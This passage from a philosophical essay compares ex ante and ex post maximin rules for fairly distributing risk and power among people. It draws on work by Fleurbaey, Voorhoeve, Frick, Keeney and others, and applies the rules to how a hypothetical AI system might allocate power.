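Utilitarianism meets all these conditions, because its e is the average. The special concern for the worst off comes from a further axiom, Hammond Equity. Suppose Ann has more than Ben under both options, whatever happens. Then any gain for Ben, however small, makes up for any loss to Ann that leaves her no worse off than he is. For example, (2, 1.01) is at least as good as (10, 1). In the 2006 draft, Fleurbaey proves that ex post maximin is the only rule that combines Hammond Equity with four other conditions:

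- Replacing the distribution in one realisation with an equally good one changes nothing.
- The rule respects people's prospects when they all share the same risk.
- More for everyone in every realisation is better.
- The ranking is continuous, so it does not jump when the figures change very slightly.

The argument about information supports ranking options by expected e, but it does not support Hammond Equity. If e is calculated with square roots, the e of (10, 0) is 2.5 bits. A judge who calculated it that way could accept everything Fleurbaey says about the coin and still toss it if the split gave each person less than 2.5 bits. An AI system's designers need a separate argument for giving the worst off absolute priority.

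The draft also derives an ex post version of leximin. Gustafsson's difficulty was that leximin cannot give each realisation a single number. Fleurbaey avoids this by taking the expected power of whoever is lowest, then of whoever is second lowest, and so on, and comparing the resulting lists by leximin. An even chance of (4, 9) or (7, 4) has the list (4, 8), so it beats a sure (4, 4), whereas ex post maximin treats them as equal. The derivation drops continuity and adds three requirements. Names must not matter, a gain for one person in every realisation with no loss to anyone must count as an improvement, and the rule must respect people's prospects whenever their order from worst to best off is the same in every realisation. Ex post leximin still gives no value to a fair chance, because the coin toss and naming Ben both have the list (0, 10).

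### When only one person takes the risk

The working paper also raises a problem for this approach that Fleurbaey considers serious. Suppose that Ann and Ben have 4 bits each, and that Ann can exchange hers for an even chance of 10 or 0, while Ben keeps his 4 either way. The exchange would raise Ann's expected power to 5. However, the lowest power would then be either 4 or 0, so B would fall from 4 to 2 and ex post maximin rejects the exchange. It would reject the exchange even if Ann's chance of losing were one in a thousand, because B would still fall to 3.996. If Ben had 12 bits, the rule would allow the even gamble, since Ann would be worst off either way and B would rise from 4 to 5. Whether Ann may take a risk that affects only her therefore depends on how much power Ben has. Fleurbaey points out that in real life the only people who face no risk are the dead, so a decision about future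 risks could depend on how well past generations lived.

The informed judge gives less support to the rule here. If Ann is going to win, the choice is between (10, 4) and (4, 4), and anyone who gives her gain some weight prefers the gamble. Ex post maximin gives her gain no weight because she is no longer the worst off. Fleurbaey's working paper also describes milder rules that weight people's positions by rank. If the lower position counts for three quarters and the higher one for a quarter, the gamble with a one-in-a-thousand risk scores about 5.5, and the system would allow it. The even gamble scores 3.25, so the system would still reject it.

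A milder rule reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Fleurbaey proves that only weighted utilitarianism can satisfy dominance and also approve every shared risk that improves the prospects of those who take it when everyone else's position is certain. The conflict appears with three options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected power | Ben's expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
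| Ann gambles alone | (10.1, 5) | (0.1, 5) | 5.1 | 5 |
| Both share a gamble | (7.4, 7.4) | (2.4, 2.4) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

If the rule respects the prospects of those who take the risk, it ranks Ann's gamble above no gamble, and no gamble above the shared gamble. But someone with even a moderate dislike of inequality prefers the shared gamble's result to that of Ann's gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by dominance the shared gamble is better than Ann's.

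Fleurbaey replies that it is not strange to worry that future generations might end up worse off than past ones, and he compares this worry to familiar principles of sustainability. He also argues that Ben's presence gives some information, since the lowest level cannot be higher than Ben's. He stresses that his criteria evaluate situations, and that even if Ann's gamble creates a regrettable inequality, preventing it might make things worse. These replies are more convincing for generations than for Ann. When both options are available to her, ex post maximin would stop her from taking a tiny risk for a large gain.

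### Deciding as you would with full information

Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve also present the argument about information as a principle of rational choice in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012). Their example is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force judged that the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But routine screening would have considerably helped the women whose cancer would otherwise have gone undiagnosed and who would have been among the worst off.

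Their simplified version leaves out patient choice. Two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of two medicines. The safe medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The risky medicine leaves one boy fully sighted, with a utility of 1, and the other severely impaired, with a utility of 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to be the one who ends up fully sighted, so his expected utility is 0.825 with the risky medicine and 0.8 with the safe one. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue for the safe one as follows.

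1. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would leave Adam fully sighted and Bill severely impaired, she would rightly choose the safe one, even though total utility would be 1.6 instead of 1.65.
2. Teresa should care about how each medicine will actually affect each boy. A guardian who knows this represents a boy's interests better than one who does not.
3. If both boys had fully informed guardians, one guardian would ask for the risky medicine and the other for the safe one. Teresa can infer this without knowing which guardian would ask for which.
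4. She would side with the boy whom the risky medicine would leave worse off, whichever boy that was, and choose the safe medicine.
5. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every realisation, you should rank them that way now. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call this the Principle of Full Information.

A utilitarian would reject step 1. Supporters of the risky medicine who care about equality are more likely to reject step 2, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend with two variations on the case. In the first, Teresa knows that Bill will be the unlucky boy but his guardian does not, so she could not justify the risky medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian agreed to it. In the second, nobody knows who will be unlucky, but Teresa can easily find out and ought to do so. Both judgements seem right, but in the original case she has no way to find out. Someone could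 accept that she must use information she has or could easily get, yet deny that people's informed preferences take precedence when nobody can learn them.

The principle also leaves many cases open. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would prefer the risky medicine in one realisation and the safe one in the other, so the principle would not settle her choice. The same is true if both boys are certain to have the same result, or if Ann and Ben each toss their own coin for 10 bits or 0. Ann and Ben both win with a probability of one in four, and an informed judge would then prefer the tosses to the split. Ex post maximin still chooses the split, because the tosses have a B of only 2.5, but this relies on averaging the minimums, which the principle alone does not justify.

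Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the principle in two ways. If Teresa might turn out to prefer the safe medicine but would never prefer the risky one, she should choose the safe one. And if she would be indifferent between two options however things turned out, she should be indifferent now. The second extension seems to bring back the indifference that Diamond objected to, since it appears to make a draw between Adam and Bill no better than a medicine certain to favour Adam.

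They reply that this depends on why lotteries are fair, and discuss two views that the philosopher David Wasserman distinguished. On the prophylactic view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism. Everyone already knows that Teresa is impartial, so she has no reason to hold one. On the distributive view, an equal chance is itself something that people can share fairly. A full description of the result must then include whether the loser had a chance, as in Broome's redescription, and the draw is better in every realisation than favouring Adam. The principle is compatible with both views.

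On the distributive view, Teresa could even choose the risky medicine over the safe one if she gave limited weight to the worst off and thought that equal chances made an unequal result much less unfair. If a fair chance only reduces unfairness, a system that follows ex post maximin could not choose the toss over the split for Ann and Ben, because the loser of the toss would still be at 0 at best, while the split gives each of them 4.

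Adults in Adam and Bill's position might insist on the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would require Teresa to agree, because the medicine is hers to give and the patients' preference rests on incomplete information. But they allow that an agent whom each person has engaged to pursue his expected interests may have good reason to do what both want. An AI assistant that works for Ann and Ben jointly could be such an agent. A system that allocates resources for a public authority would be closer to the Task Force, whose members Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also hold responsible for a just distribution of health.

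### Whose complaint counts

Contractualists have a similar dispute about what we owe each person. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if and only if it is justifiable to every individual. Many small complaints cannot together outweigh a serious one, so contractualists look for the action whose strongest individual complaint is as weak as possible. This is close to maximin, except that a complaint depends on what someone stands to lose rather than how much they end up with.

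Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that when results are uncertain, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand. Aaron James and Rahul Kumar also defend ex ante versions of contractualism. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. If death counts as 0, full health as 10 and life with a paralysed leg as 8, the two maximin scores are as follows.

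| Vaccine | Result | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Each child has an independent 99.9 percent chance of full health and otherwise dies | 9.99 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 identified children die | 0 | 0 |

Frick discounts each child's complaint by how unlikely the harm is for that child. The strongest complaint against vaccine 2 is then only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and he ranks vaccine 2 first and vaccine 3 last. He argues that if Ann were the only patient, anyone who cared about her would choose vaccine 2, which gives her an expected 9.99 instead of 8. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was in their best interest when we had to choose.

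Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, we should count that person's complaint at full strength even though we cannot say who it is. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, discounts a harm according to how unlikely it is that anyone at all will suffer it. The probability that all the children survive vaccine 2 has more than 430 zeros after the decimal point, so the discount is negligible and vaccine 1 is the right choice on his account. Scanlon originally reasoned ex post but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

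Both sides prefer vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, so they agree that a child's death outweighs any number of paralysed legs when we know who will die. The ex ante side denies that we have to justify a choice to people as if they had full information. Frick holds that the justification can rely on what we know after a reasonable effort to find out, and he would allow us to skip a very expensive test to identify the children whom a vaccine cannot help. The ex post side denies that we can judge a choice for a million children by judging it for each child separately. Its supporters can agree that vaccine 2 would be right for Ann alone, because nobody else would then have a competing complaint. With a million children, however, some who receive vaccine 2 will almost certainly die when vaccine 1 would have saved them.

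Rüger uses a hostage case to argue against the ex ante view. A villain holds 26 people in separate boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots the person in the one weak box, who will die, or shoots at the other 25 boxes, which will leave the people in them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, ex ante and ex post contractualists both save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view implies letting the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make a difference, and concludes that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view.

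This is a problem for contractualists because, when everyone is equally likely to be in any position, each person's expectation is the total divided by the number of people. Here the totals are 250 and 247.5, each divided by 26. Minimising the strongest ex ante complaint then amounts to maximising the total, so small harms to many people add up and outweigh a death. Ex ante maximin has the same property. It ranks the coin above the split because the coin has the larger total, 10 bits instead of 8, and each person has the same chance of getting it.

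The ex post view also has trouble with everyday risks, because almost anything done on a large scale will eventually harm somebody. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Ex post maximin is open to much the same criticism. Suppose a million people have 4 bits each, and an AI system can raise everyone to 5 at an independent one-in-a-million risk to each person of losing everything. Each person's expected power would be almost exactly 5, but the chance that nobody loses everything is only about 37 percent, so B falls from 4 to about 1.8 and the rule forbids the improvement.

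Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues against the most popular versions of both the ex ante and ex post views. He argues that removing a slight risk of serious harm to many people sometimes takes priority over saving a few who are certain to suffer that harm.

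## What each rule says about who loses power, how many, and whether together

The two maximin rules often disagree about risks of disempowerment. Their verdicts depend on whether people lose power together, how many people face the risk, and how much each stands to lose. The differences are easiest to see when everyone either keeps 10 bits or loses everything. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, study risks with only two outcomes for each person, life or death, and total disempowerment has the same form. The lowest power in a realisation is then 10 if nobody loses and 0 if anybody does, so the two scores become

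A = 10 × (1 − the highest risk that any one person faces)

B = 10 × (the probability that nobody loses)

In the 2006 draft, Fleurbaey doubts that maximin should treat deaths this way, because a death shortens a life but doesn't usually make the well-being of the whole life low. This doubt has less force if an AI system counts the power people will have from now on, since someone who loses it for good has 0 bits by that measure.

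When one of these scores gives a bad result, the cause may be the minimum or whether the expectation is taken before or after it. One way to tell is to keep that order and replace the minimum with a milder function, such as the square-root version of the equally distributed equivalent, which is 2.5 bits for (10, 0), where the minimum is 0. If the bad result disappears, the minimum caused it.

### Losing together or separately

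Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 bits each, and compare four ways in which they might lose them.

| Pattern | Nobody loses | One loses | Both lose | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben loses for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides which of them loses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Each faces a separate 50% risk | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both face the same 50% risk | ½ | 0 | ½ | 5 | 5 |

In the last three rows, each person has an even chance of 10 bits or 0. The ex ante rule uses only these individual chances, so it ranks the three rows equally. The ex post rule ranks the shared risk highest because that row has the best chance that nobody loses. If ρ is the correlation between the two losses, which runs from −1 (exactly one person loses) to 1 (both lose or neither does), then B = 2.5 × (1 + ρ).

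Suppose an AI system stores the credentials that Ann and Ben need for nearly everything they do, and any server it uses has a 10% chance of failing for good. If both depend on one server, B is 9. If each has a separate server and the failures are independent, B is 8.1. The ex post rule therefore ranks the shared server higher, even though engineers usually try to avoid a single point of failure. The ex ante rule scores both arrangements 9.

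The two rules disagree because one takes the expectation before combining people's power and the other takes it after, not because they use the minimum. With square roots instead, the ex post scores are 2.5 for the coin, 3.75 for the separate risks and 5 for the shared risk, the same order as with the minimum. Any ex post measure that values (10, 0) at less than 5 bits each also gives that order, while any measure that uses only people's expected power can't reflect the correlation between their outcomes.

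It is less clear which verdict is right. Fleurbaey credits Broome with observing that the shared risk gives each person the same prospect as the coin but produces less inequality. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive to rank the shared risk first, the coin second and a certain loss for one person last. Neither maximin rule gives this ranking, since each ties two of the three. But changing the correlation doesn't change anyone's own chances, so it is hard to name anyone it harms. Fleurbaey answers this too with his argument about information, since the correlation can reveal what someone who knew the truth would choose.

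The table leaves out the possibility that if Ann loses her power and Ben keeps his, he may be able to help her recover. Suppose that whoever loses alone ends up with r bits thanks to the other's help, but nobody can help if both lose. The coin then has a B of r and the separate risks have a B of 2.5 + r/2, while the shared risk still has a B of 5. The shared risk therefore ranks first under the ex post rule only if r is below 5. Ben might also use his power against Ann, but that wouldn't change the scores in this example because she can't fall below 0 bits.

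### One certain loss or a likely catastrophe

Research on public safety has dealt with a similar conflict. According to Fleurbaey, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) for risk equity, the principle that if people face independent risks of death that add up to a fixed total, a more equal distribution of those risks is better. Keeney also noted that many people favour catastrophe avoidance. For a given expected number of deaths, they prefer a high probability of a few deaths to a low probability of many.

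Keeney showed that an impartial evaluator who maximises expected utility cannot satisfy both risk equity and catastrophe avoidance. Such an evaluator gives each possible number of deaths f a value u(f) and ranks policies by the expected value of u(f). Risk equity requires u(f) to be less than ½[u(f − 1) + u(f + 1)], and catastrophe avoidance requires it to be greater.

Risk equity conflicts with catastrophe avoidance in the case of Ann and Ben. Moving from Ben's certain loss to separate risks lowers the probability that exactly one of them loses by ½ and raises the probabilities that nobody loses and that both lose by ¼ each. Moving from separate risks to a shared risk changes the probabilities by the same amounts. If an evaluator's score is linear in these probabilities and the evaluator approves of the first change, as risk equity requires, they must also approve of the second, and so prefer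 a 50% chance that both lose to the certainty that one does. An evaluator who puts catastrophe avoidance first would instead rather let Ben lose for certain than have both face separate risks. Fleurbaey's working paper cites Keeney for this point and adds that concentrating risk on a few people goes against the most basic idea of equity.

Ex post maximin agrees with risk equity, because its score rises by 2.5 with each change. Ex ante maximin isn't linear in the probabilities, so Keeney's result doesn't apply to it. Its score rises from 0 to 5 with the first change and stays at 5 with the second. It still violates catastrophe avoidance, since it gives the shared risk a score of 5 and Ben's certain loss a score of 0. Broome had questioned whether expected utility was suitable for discussing fair chances. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), the mathematician Peter Fishburn examined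 which requirements of this kind are compatible with each other, both with and without expected utility.

A preference for the shared risk is defensible when the expected number of losses is the same. Fleurbaey argues for it by symmetry with gains. A 1-in-n chance that n people all gain $10 seems better, on grounds of equity, than the certainty that one of them gains $10. The same should then hold for losing $10, and an early death is a loss of a larger size. But maximin goes much further than this argument. Take 1,000 people with 10 bits each:

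| Prospect | Expected number who lose | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that all 1,000 lose, otherwise nobody | 990 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One person loses for certain, and a lot decides who | 1 | 9.99 | 0 |
| One named person loses for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ex post rule ranks a 99% chance of universal disempowerment above the certainty that exactly one person loses power. It would do so even at 99.9999%, because any chance that nobody loses power is better than none. The ex ante rule reverses this ranking if a lottery decides who loses, but gives the same ranking as the ex post rule if the loser is already known. So an AI system that follows the ex ante rule would let one person lose power to protect 1,000 people from catastrophe, as long as it doesn't yet know who that person will be.

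This counts against maximin itself. If square roots replace the minimum, one certain loss among 1,000 people scores 9.98 and the likely catastrophe scores 0.1, both for an ex post judge and for an ex ante judge who knows who the victim is. An ex post judge using square roots would still prefer a shared risk to one certain loss, but only if the risk was below about 0.2%, or two expected losses. Leximin doesn't help, because it looks beyond the lowest figures only when they are tied, and here they are 0.1 and 0.

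A rule's ranking can also reverse if the one person certain to lose power keeps a little of it. If that person kept 0.2 bits, both rules would rank the certain loss above the 99% risk of catastrophe, but with 0.05 bits the ex post rule would again rank the risk higher. The decision about the other 999 people then depends on a fraction of a bit that the system may be unable to measure reliably.

Fleurbaey accepts that maximin can't accommodate a preference for avoiding catastrophes, and mentions two ways to make sense of that preference. One is to give up the aversion to inequality for very large losses and adopt "triage" preferences, which minimise the number of people who suffer such losses. One painful death may then be less bad than two painless ones. Applied to power, this would mean minimising the number of people who lose it, which is close to what utilitarianism does when every loss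 is the same size.

The other way is to count effects on later generations. One death may prevent a few descendants from existing, but the death of a whole population prevents everyone who would have come after it from existing. The working paper suggests that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people mainly because of this worry, and that the answer is to include future generations in the population from the start. That works for a measure that depends on how many people are affected, but not for ex post maximin. If universal disempowerment today also left every later generation with 0 bits, including them would add more zeros to a realisation whose minimum was already 0, and B would stay at 0.1.

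### How many people face the risk

Vaccine 2 in Frick's example had an A of 9.99 and a B close to 0, because a million children each faced an independent risk of 1 in 1,000. If everyone has 10 bits of power and faces the same independent risk of losing them, B is 10 × 0.999ⁿ for n people, so it falls quickly even in much smaller groups, while A stays at 9.99:

| People | Expected number who lose | A | B |
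|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 9.99 | 9.98 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.99 | 3.68 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9.99 | 0.0005 |
| 8 billion | 8 million | 9.99 | practically 0 |

For 10,000 people, the ex post rule ranks giving everyone a thousandth of a bit for certain as the better option. For 1,000 people, it also ranks a 60% chance that they all lose their power as better than an independent 1 in 1,000 risk for each person, because the chance that nobody loses power is 40% with the shared risk and about 37% with the separate risks. The expected number of people who lose power is 600 with the shared risk, compared with one with the separate risks.

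The problem with large populations again comes from using the minimum. Averaging over realisations last doesn't cause it by itself. With square roots instead of the minimum, an ex post judge gives the independent risks a score of about 9.98 whether there are 1,000 people or 8 billion, because the share of people who lose stays close to 1 in 1,000.

The ex ante rule has its own fault, which is that its score doesn't depend on how many people face the greatest risk. If one person faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other 999 face none, A is 9.99, the same as when all 1,000 face that risk independently. The ex post scores for the two cases differ, at 9.99 and 3.68. Ex ante leximin would also distinguish the cases, because the other 999 people have better prospects in the first, so the fault comes from plain maximin and not from judging by prospects.

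With independent risks, the two ways of judging also have more in common than the table suggests. The probability that nobody loses is the product of each person's chance of keeping their power, so if aᵢ is person i's expected power,

B = 10 × (a₁/10) × (a₂/10) × … × (aₙ/10)

B rises whenever everyone's expected power rises, so ex post maximin never violates ex ante Pareto when choosing among independent all-or-nothing risks, although it does when it chooses the split over the coin. Bovens and Fleurbaey find that when each person has only two possible outcomes, there are more ways to respect ex ante and ex post objectives together than in the general setting of Harsanyi's theorem. The ex post rule also satisfies risk equity, because B is a product. If Ann faces a 50% risk and Ben a 10% risk, B is 4.5, and if each faces a 30% risk, it is 4.9. The ex ante rule also ranks the equal risks higher,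 with scores of 5 and 7.

The two rules can still give different answers about whether to help one person in great danger or many people in slight danger. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people are much more willing to rescue identified victims than to pay for prevention, even when prevention would save more lives. Suppose Ann has a 50% risk of losing her 10 bits, 1,000 other people each have a risk of 2 in 1,000, and all the risks are independent. The system can either cut Ann's risk to 10%, which prevents 0.4 losses in expectation, or halve everyone else's risk, which prevents one. Under the ex ante rule, the system helps Ann, because that raises the lowest expected power from 5 bits to 9, while helping the others leaves it at 5. Under the ex post rule, it helps the others, because B is then about 1.8 instead of 1.2.

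If the general precaution also prevented only 0.4 losses, B would be about 1.0 for the precaution and 1.2 for helping Ann, and both rules would help her. If Ann were certain to lose without help, both rules would help her however many others the precaution could save, because otherwise somebody would be certain to lose. Fleurbaey uses this kind of reasoning to show that an ex post view can support a duty of rescue. But a rule that saves Ann however many others lose has the same fault as one that accepts a likely catastrophe to avoid a certain loss.

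*Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) contains a parallel result about population size. In its model, a planner must divide a fixed supply, such as medical equipment in a pandemic, among recipients whose needs become known one after another. The two scores apply to the share of each recipient's need that the planner meets.

One of their examples has two recipients who may each need the whole supply. It is equally likely that neither needs anything, that only the first does, or that both do. A recipient who needs nothing counts as fully supplied. If the planner gives the first recipient two thirds of the supply when the need arises and keeps the rest for the second, each can expect to have 7/9 of their need met, the best possible ex ante score. The best ex post score is 2/3, which the planner can reach by giving the first recipient anything from half to all of the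 supply. Giving the first recipient everything does not lower this score because the gain when only the first needs help offsets the loss when both do.

Manshadi and colleagues prove worst-case guarantees for this problem, expressed as a fraction of what the planner could achieve if the needs were known and had the same expected total. When expected need is at least twice the supply, the best ex post guarantee for n recipients is (n + 1)/2n, which is 75% for two recipients, 55% for ten, and approaches 50% as n grows. The best ex ante guarantee doesn't depend on the number of recipients, because the planner can divide the supply among them in proportion to their expected need and so turn the problem into n single-recipient problems.

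Like B, the ex post guarantee falls as the number of people grows, but it never drops below 50%. The supply is divisible, so the planner can ration it rather than leave the last recipient with nothing. B fell to almost nothing because each loss was total and the system could not spread it. The ex post rule would be much less restrictive for an AI system that could turn the complete disempowerment of a few people into small reductions in power for many.

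Manshadi and colleagues also find that one simple policy achieves the best guarantee on both scores. It gives each recipient a fraction of the remaining supply equal to their need divided by the sum of that need and the need still expected from later recipients. A variant of the policy never meets a larger share of anyone's need than the lowest share so far. This variant does at least as well ex post, but its ex ante guarantee is worse, and the last recipient always has the lowest share if they need anything. The ex post score doesn't reflect this bias because it measures how low the lowest share is, not who keeps getting it.

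### Unequal stakes and unequal odds

Now suppose people have different amounts to gain. The system can help either Ann, who would get 10 bits of power, or Ben, who would get 5, and the other person gets nothing. If it helps Ann with probability q, her expected power is 10q and Ben's is 5(1 − q). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = ⅓. Ex ante maximin therefore gives Ann a one-third chance of help and Ben two thirds, for an A of about 3.3, compared with 2.5 for a fair coin. B is 0 for every q because one person always gets nothing, so the ex post rule ranks all values of q equally.

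The rule equalises expected power rather than chances, so the less a person would gain from winning, the better their odds have to be. If the system's help would give Ben only 0.1 bits, he would have a 99% chance of getting it. Ann and Ben would then expect about 0.1 bits each, or 0.2 in total, while a fair coin would give an expected total of 5.05 bits. People who favour lotteries because equal claims deserve equal chances, as Diamond did, have no reason to want these odds.

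Maximin produces this result, and other ways of judging prospects don't. If the system maximised the geometric mean of Ann's and Ben's expected power, it would toss a fair coin whatever the prizes were, because √(10q × 5(1 − q)) is highest at q = ½. If it used the square-root measure, it would give Ann the two-thirds chance, because she gains more from winning. Someone can therefore judge by people's prospects without accepting that the smallest prize should come with the best odds.

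Unequal starting power similarly complicates Keeney's principle of risk equity. Under this principle, the system should equalise the probabilities of loss, which makes sense if everyone stands to lose the same amount. Suppose Ann has 10 bits and Ben has 5, and one of them must bear a 20% risk of losing everything. If Ann bears it, her expected power is 8 and Ben's is 5, so A is 5. If Ben bears it, his expected power is 4, so A is 4. Ann therefore bears the risk under the ex ante rule. The ex post rule ranks the two options equally, because the lowest power is 5 if nobody loses and 0 if either does, so B is 4 both ways.

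The ex ante rule seems to give the better result in this case, since Ben is already the less powerful of the two. But that result depends on giving strict priority to the worst off. A milder measure with square roots would put the risk on Ben, whether one averages first or last, because he loses 1 bit in expectation from a 20% risk and Ann would lose 2. The priority that leads maximin to accept a 99% chance of catastrophe also protects Ben here.

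## Chance, ignorance and lotteries the system runs itself

Both maximin scores are averages weighted by probabilities, and an AI system's probabilities can come from its own random choice of action, from events that are not yet settled, such as the weather, or from settled facts that it doesn't know. Neither A nor B distinguishes between these sources, so a system that follows either rule treats a coin it is about to toss the same way as a document it hasn't read.

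### A coin, a storm and a sealed record

Suppose again that the system must choose between the split and a gamble that gives either Ann or Ben all 10 bits. There are three versions of what decides who gets them:

- The system tosses a fair coin.
- A storm will cut off either Ann's town or Ben's tonight, with equal probability. The system can do nothing, or it can spend the day preparing both towns, which leaves each person with 4 bits.
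- Last week an office decided whom to cut off and put the name in a sealed record. The system has no evidence about the name. It can let the decision take effect or replace it with the split.

The scores are the same in every version, so a system following the ex ante rule accepts the gamble in all three, and one following the ex post rule never does.

However, the three probabilities aren't equally reliable. The system can make sure that its coin is fair, but it has to estimate the storm's path, and it gives the record even odds only because it lacks evidence. If the office in fact picks people like Ben nine times out of ten, his expected power is 1 bit and the split would have been better even by the ex ante rule. B is 0 either way, because someone loses whichever name is in the record. The ex ante rule is thus more exposed to mistakes about who will lose. If the system can swap the two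 people's places, it can guard against this mistake by tossing its own coin to decide whether to swap them. Ben then loses with a probability of one half, whichever name is in the record.

The record also differs from the coin because the system might be able to open it. If it reads Ben's name, his expected power under the office's decision drops to 0, so the ex ante rule now favours the split. The same happens if it reads Ann's name. Opening the record therefore leads to a sure 4 bits each, while leaving it sealed has an A of 5. Unless the system can commit to ignoring the name, the ex ante rule gives it a reason to stay ignorant, even if doing so lowers each person's expected power by almost 1 bit. Under the ex post rule, it chooses the split whether or not it looks. If Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right that there is a duty to find out who will lose when that is easy, giving the system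 a reason to stay ignorant is a serious fault in the ex ante rule.

Nobody has chosen to impose the risk from the storm. In *Fairness under Uncertainty*, Gajdos and Tallon (2002) argue that people should bear such outside risks as equally as possible, so that nobody envies anyone else however things turn out. Their example is unemployment benefit. If people can't affect their own chances of losing their jobs, it is hard to justify leaving the unlucky ones envious. They prove that equal shares are also efficient beforehand if everyone dislikes risk, everyone has the same beliefs and the total to be shared is the same in every state. This result doesn't settle the case of Ann and Ben, where sharing wastes 2 of the 10 bits.

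### Whether ignorance gives anyone a chance

If the record names Ben, he will lose his power unless somebody intervenes. The 5 bits of expected power that the system assigns to him describe its information, not anything he has. Broome thought that a person who loses has a complaint if winning was never a real possibility, and for Ben it wasn't. A system that had read the record could raise his expected power from 0 back to 5 by deleting what it had read, but this would do nothing for him.

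One reply is that coins are no different. Otsuka (2017), in *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, argues that the chances in a lottery are almost certainly a matter of our ignorance. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads only because we don't know enough about the toss. This is even clearer for a computer, since most programs produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed. Once the seed is set, the result is already fixed, as it is in a sealed record. Otsuka (2023), in *Determinism and the value and fairness of lotteries*, nevertheless argues that equal chances of this kind make things fairer when people have equal claims to something indivisible. Frick makes the related point that, as far as self-interest goes, someone with a ticket for a truly random lottery would have no good reason to refuse to swap it for a scratch card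 with the same odds plus a little cash.

The other reply is that the system has nothing better than these probabilities to use when it has to choose. This applies to both rules, because B is an expectation too. If there were an even chance that the record was blank and both people would keep 10 bits, B would be 5, and that figure would also rest on ignorance. Someone who refuses to use such probabilities can't apply either rule.

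This second reply justifies using the 5 bits to make a decision, but it doesn't show that Ben received anything of value from the system's ignorance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave room for the view that objective chances contribute more to fairness than subjective ones. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, denies that equal prospects have any intrinsic worth, an objection that would apply equally to the coin and the record.

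The two differ in practice even if both are predetermined. Nobody who chose the seed of a well-run draw knew whom it would favour, but someone in the office chose Ben's name and may have had a bad reason. The system's ignorance can't remove any such bias. So it seems reasonable to count Ben's 5 bits as a fair chance only if a fair draw put his name in the record.

### When each person expects to win

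Ann and Ben may also disagree about the odds. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the storm will hit Ben's town, and Ben is 90% sure that it will hit Ann's. If the system does nothing, each expects 9 bits, for a total of 18, although only 10 will exist. If the system calculates each person's prospects from that person's own beliefs, the ex ante rule requires it to do nothing, even when preparing both towns would leave Ann and Ben with 8.9 bits each.

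Mongin and Pivato give an example of a gamble in which one of two people will gain 20 and the other will lose 10. Each thinks they have a 60% chance of being the winner, so each expects a gain of 8. Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity, because the two disagree both about the facts and about which result is better, and the disagreements cancel out.

The ex ante rule is more plausible if the system uses its own probabilities for everybody. With even odds on the storm, the system prepares both towns whenever that leaves each person with more than 5 bits. But it then overrides what Ann and Ben both want, and respect for unanimous preferences was the rule's main advantage over the ex post rule. A supporter of the ex ante rule has to say that unanimity counts only when people's beliefs match the system's, or at least don't conflict with them in this way.

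The difficulty isn't special to maximin. Economists speak of *risk* when everyone uses the same known probabilities, as in roulette, and of *uncertainty* when people have to form their own, as in betting on horses. Mongin and Pivato define an ex ante criterion, which respects unanimous preferences between prospects and assumes that each individual maximises expected utility, and an ex post criterion, which respects unanimous preferences between final outcomes and has society maximise expected utility. Under risk, Harsanyi's weighted sum satisfies both. Under uncertainty, such a sum gives each state s the term

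a₁q₁(s)U₁(s) + a₂q₂(s)U₂(s)

where q₁(s) and q₂(s) are the probabilities that Ann and Ben assign to the state. If these are equal, they factor out and leave a single social utility function. If they differ, the relative weight of Ann and Ben changes from state to state. With equal weights a₁ and a₂, Ann's utility counts nine times as much as Ben's if the storm hits his town, and his counts nine times as much as hers if it hits hers. The sum therefore favours whoever turns out to be the winner.

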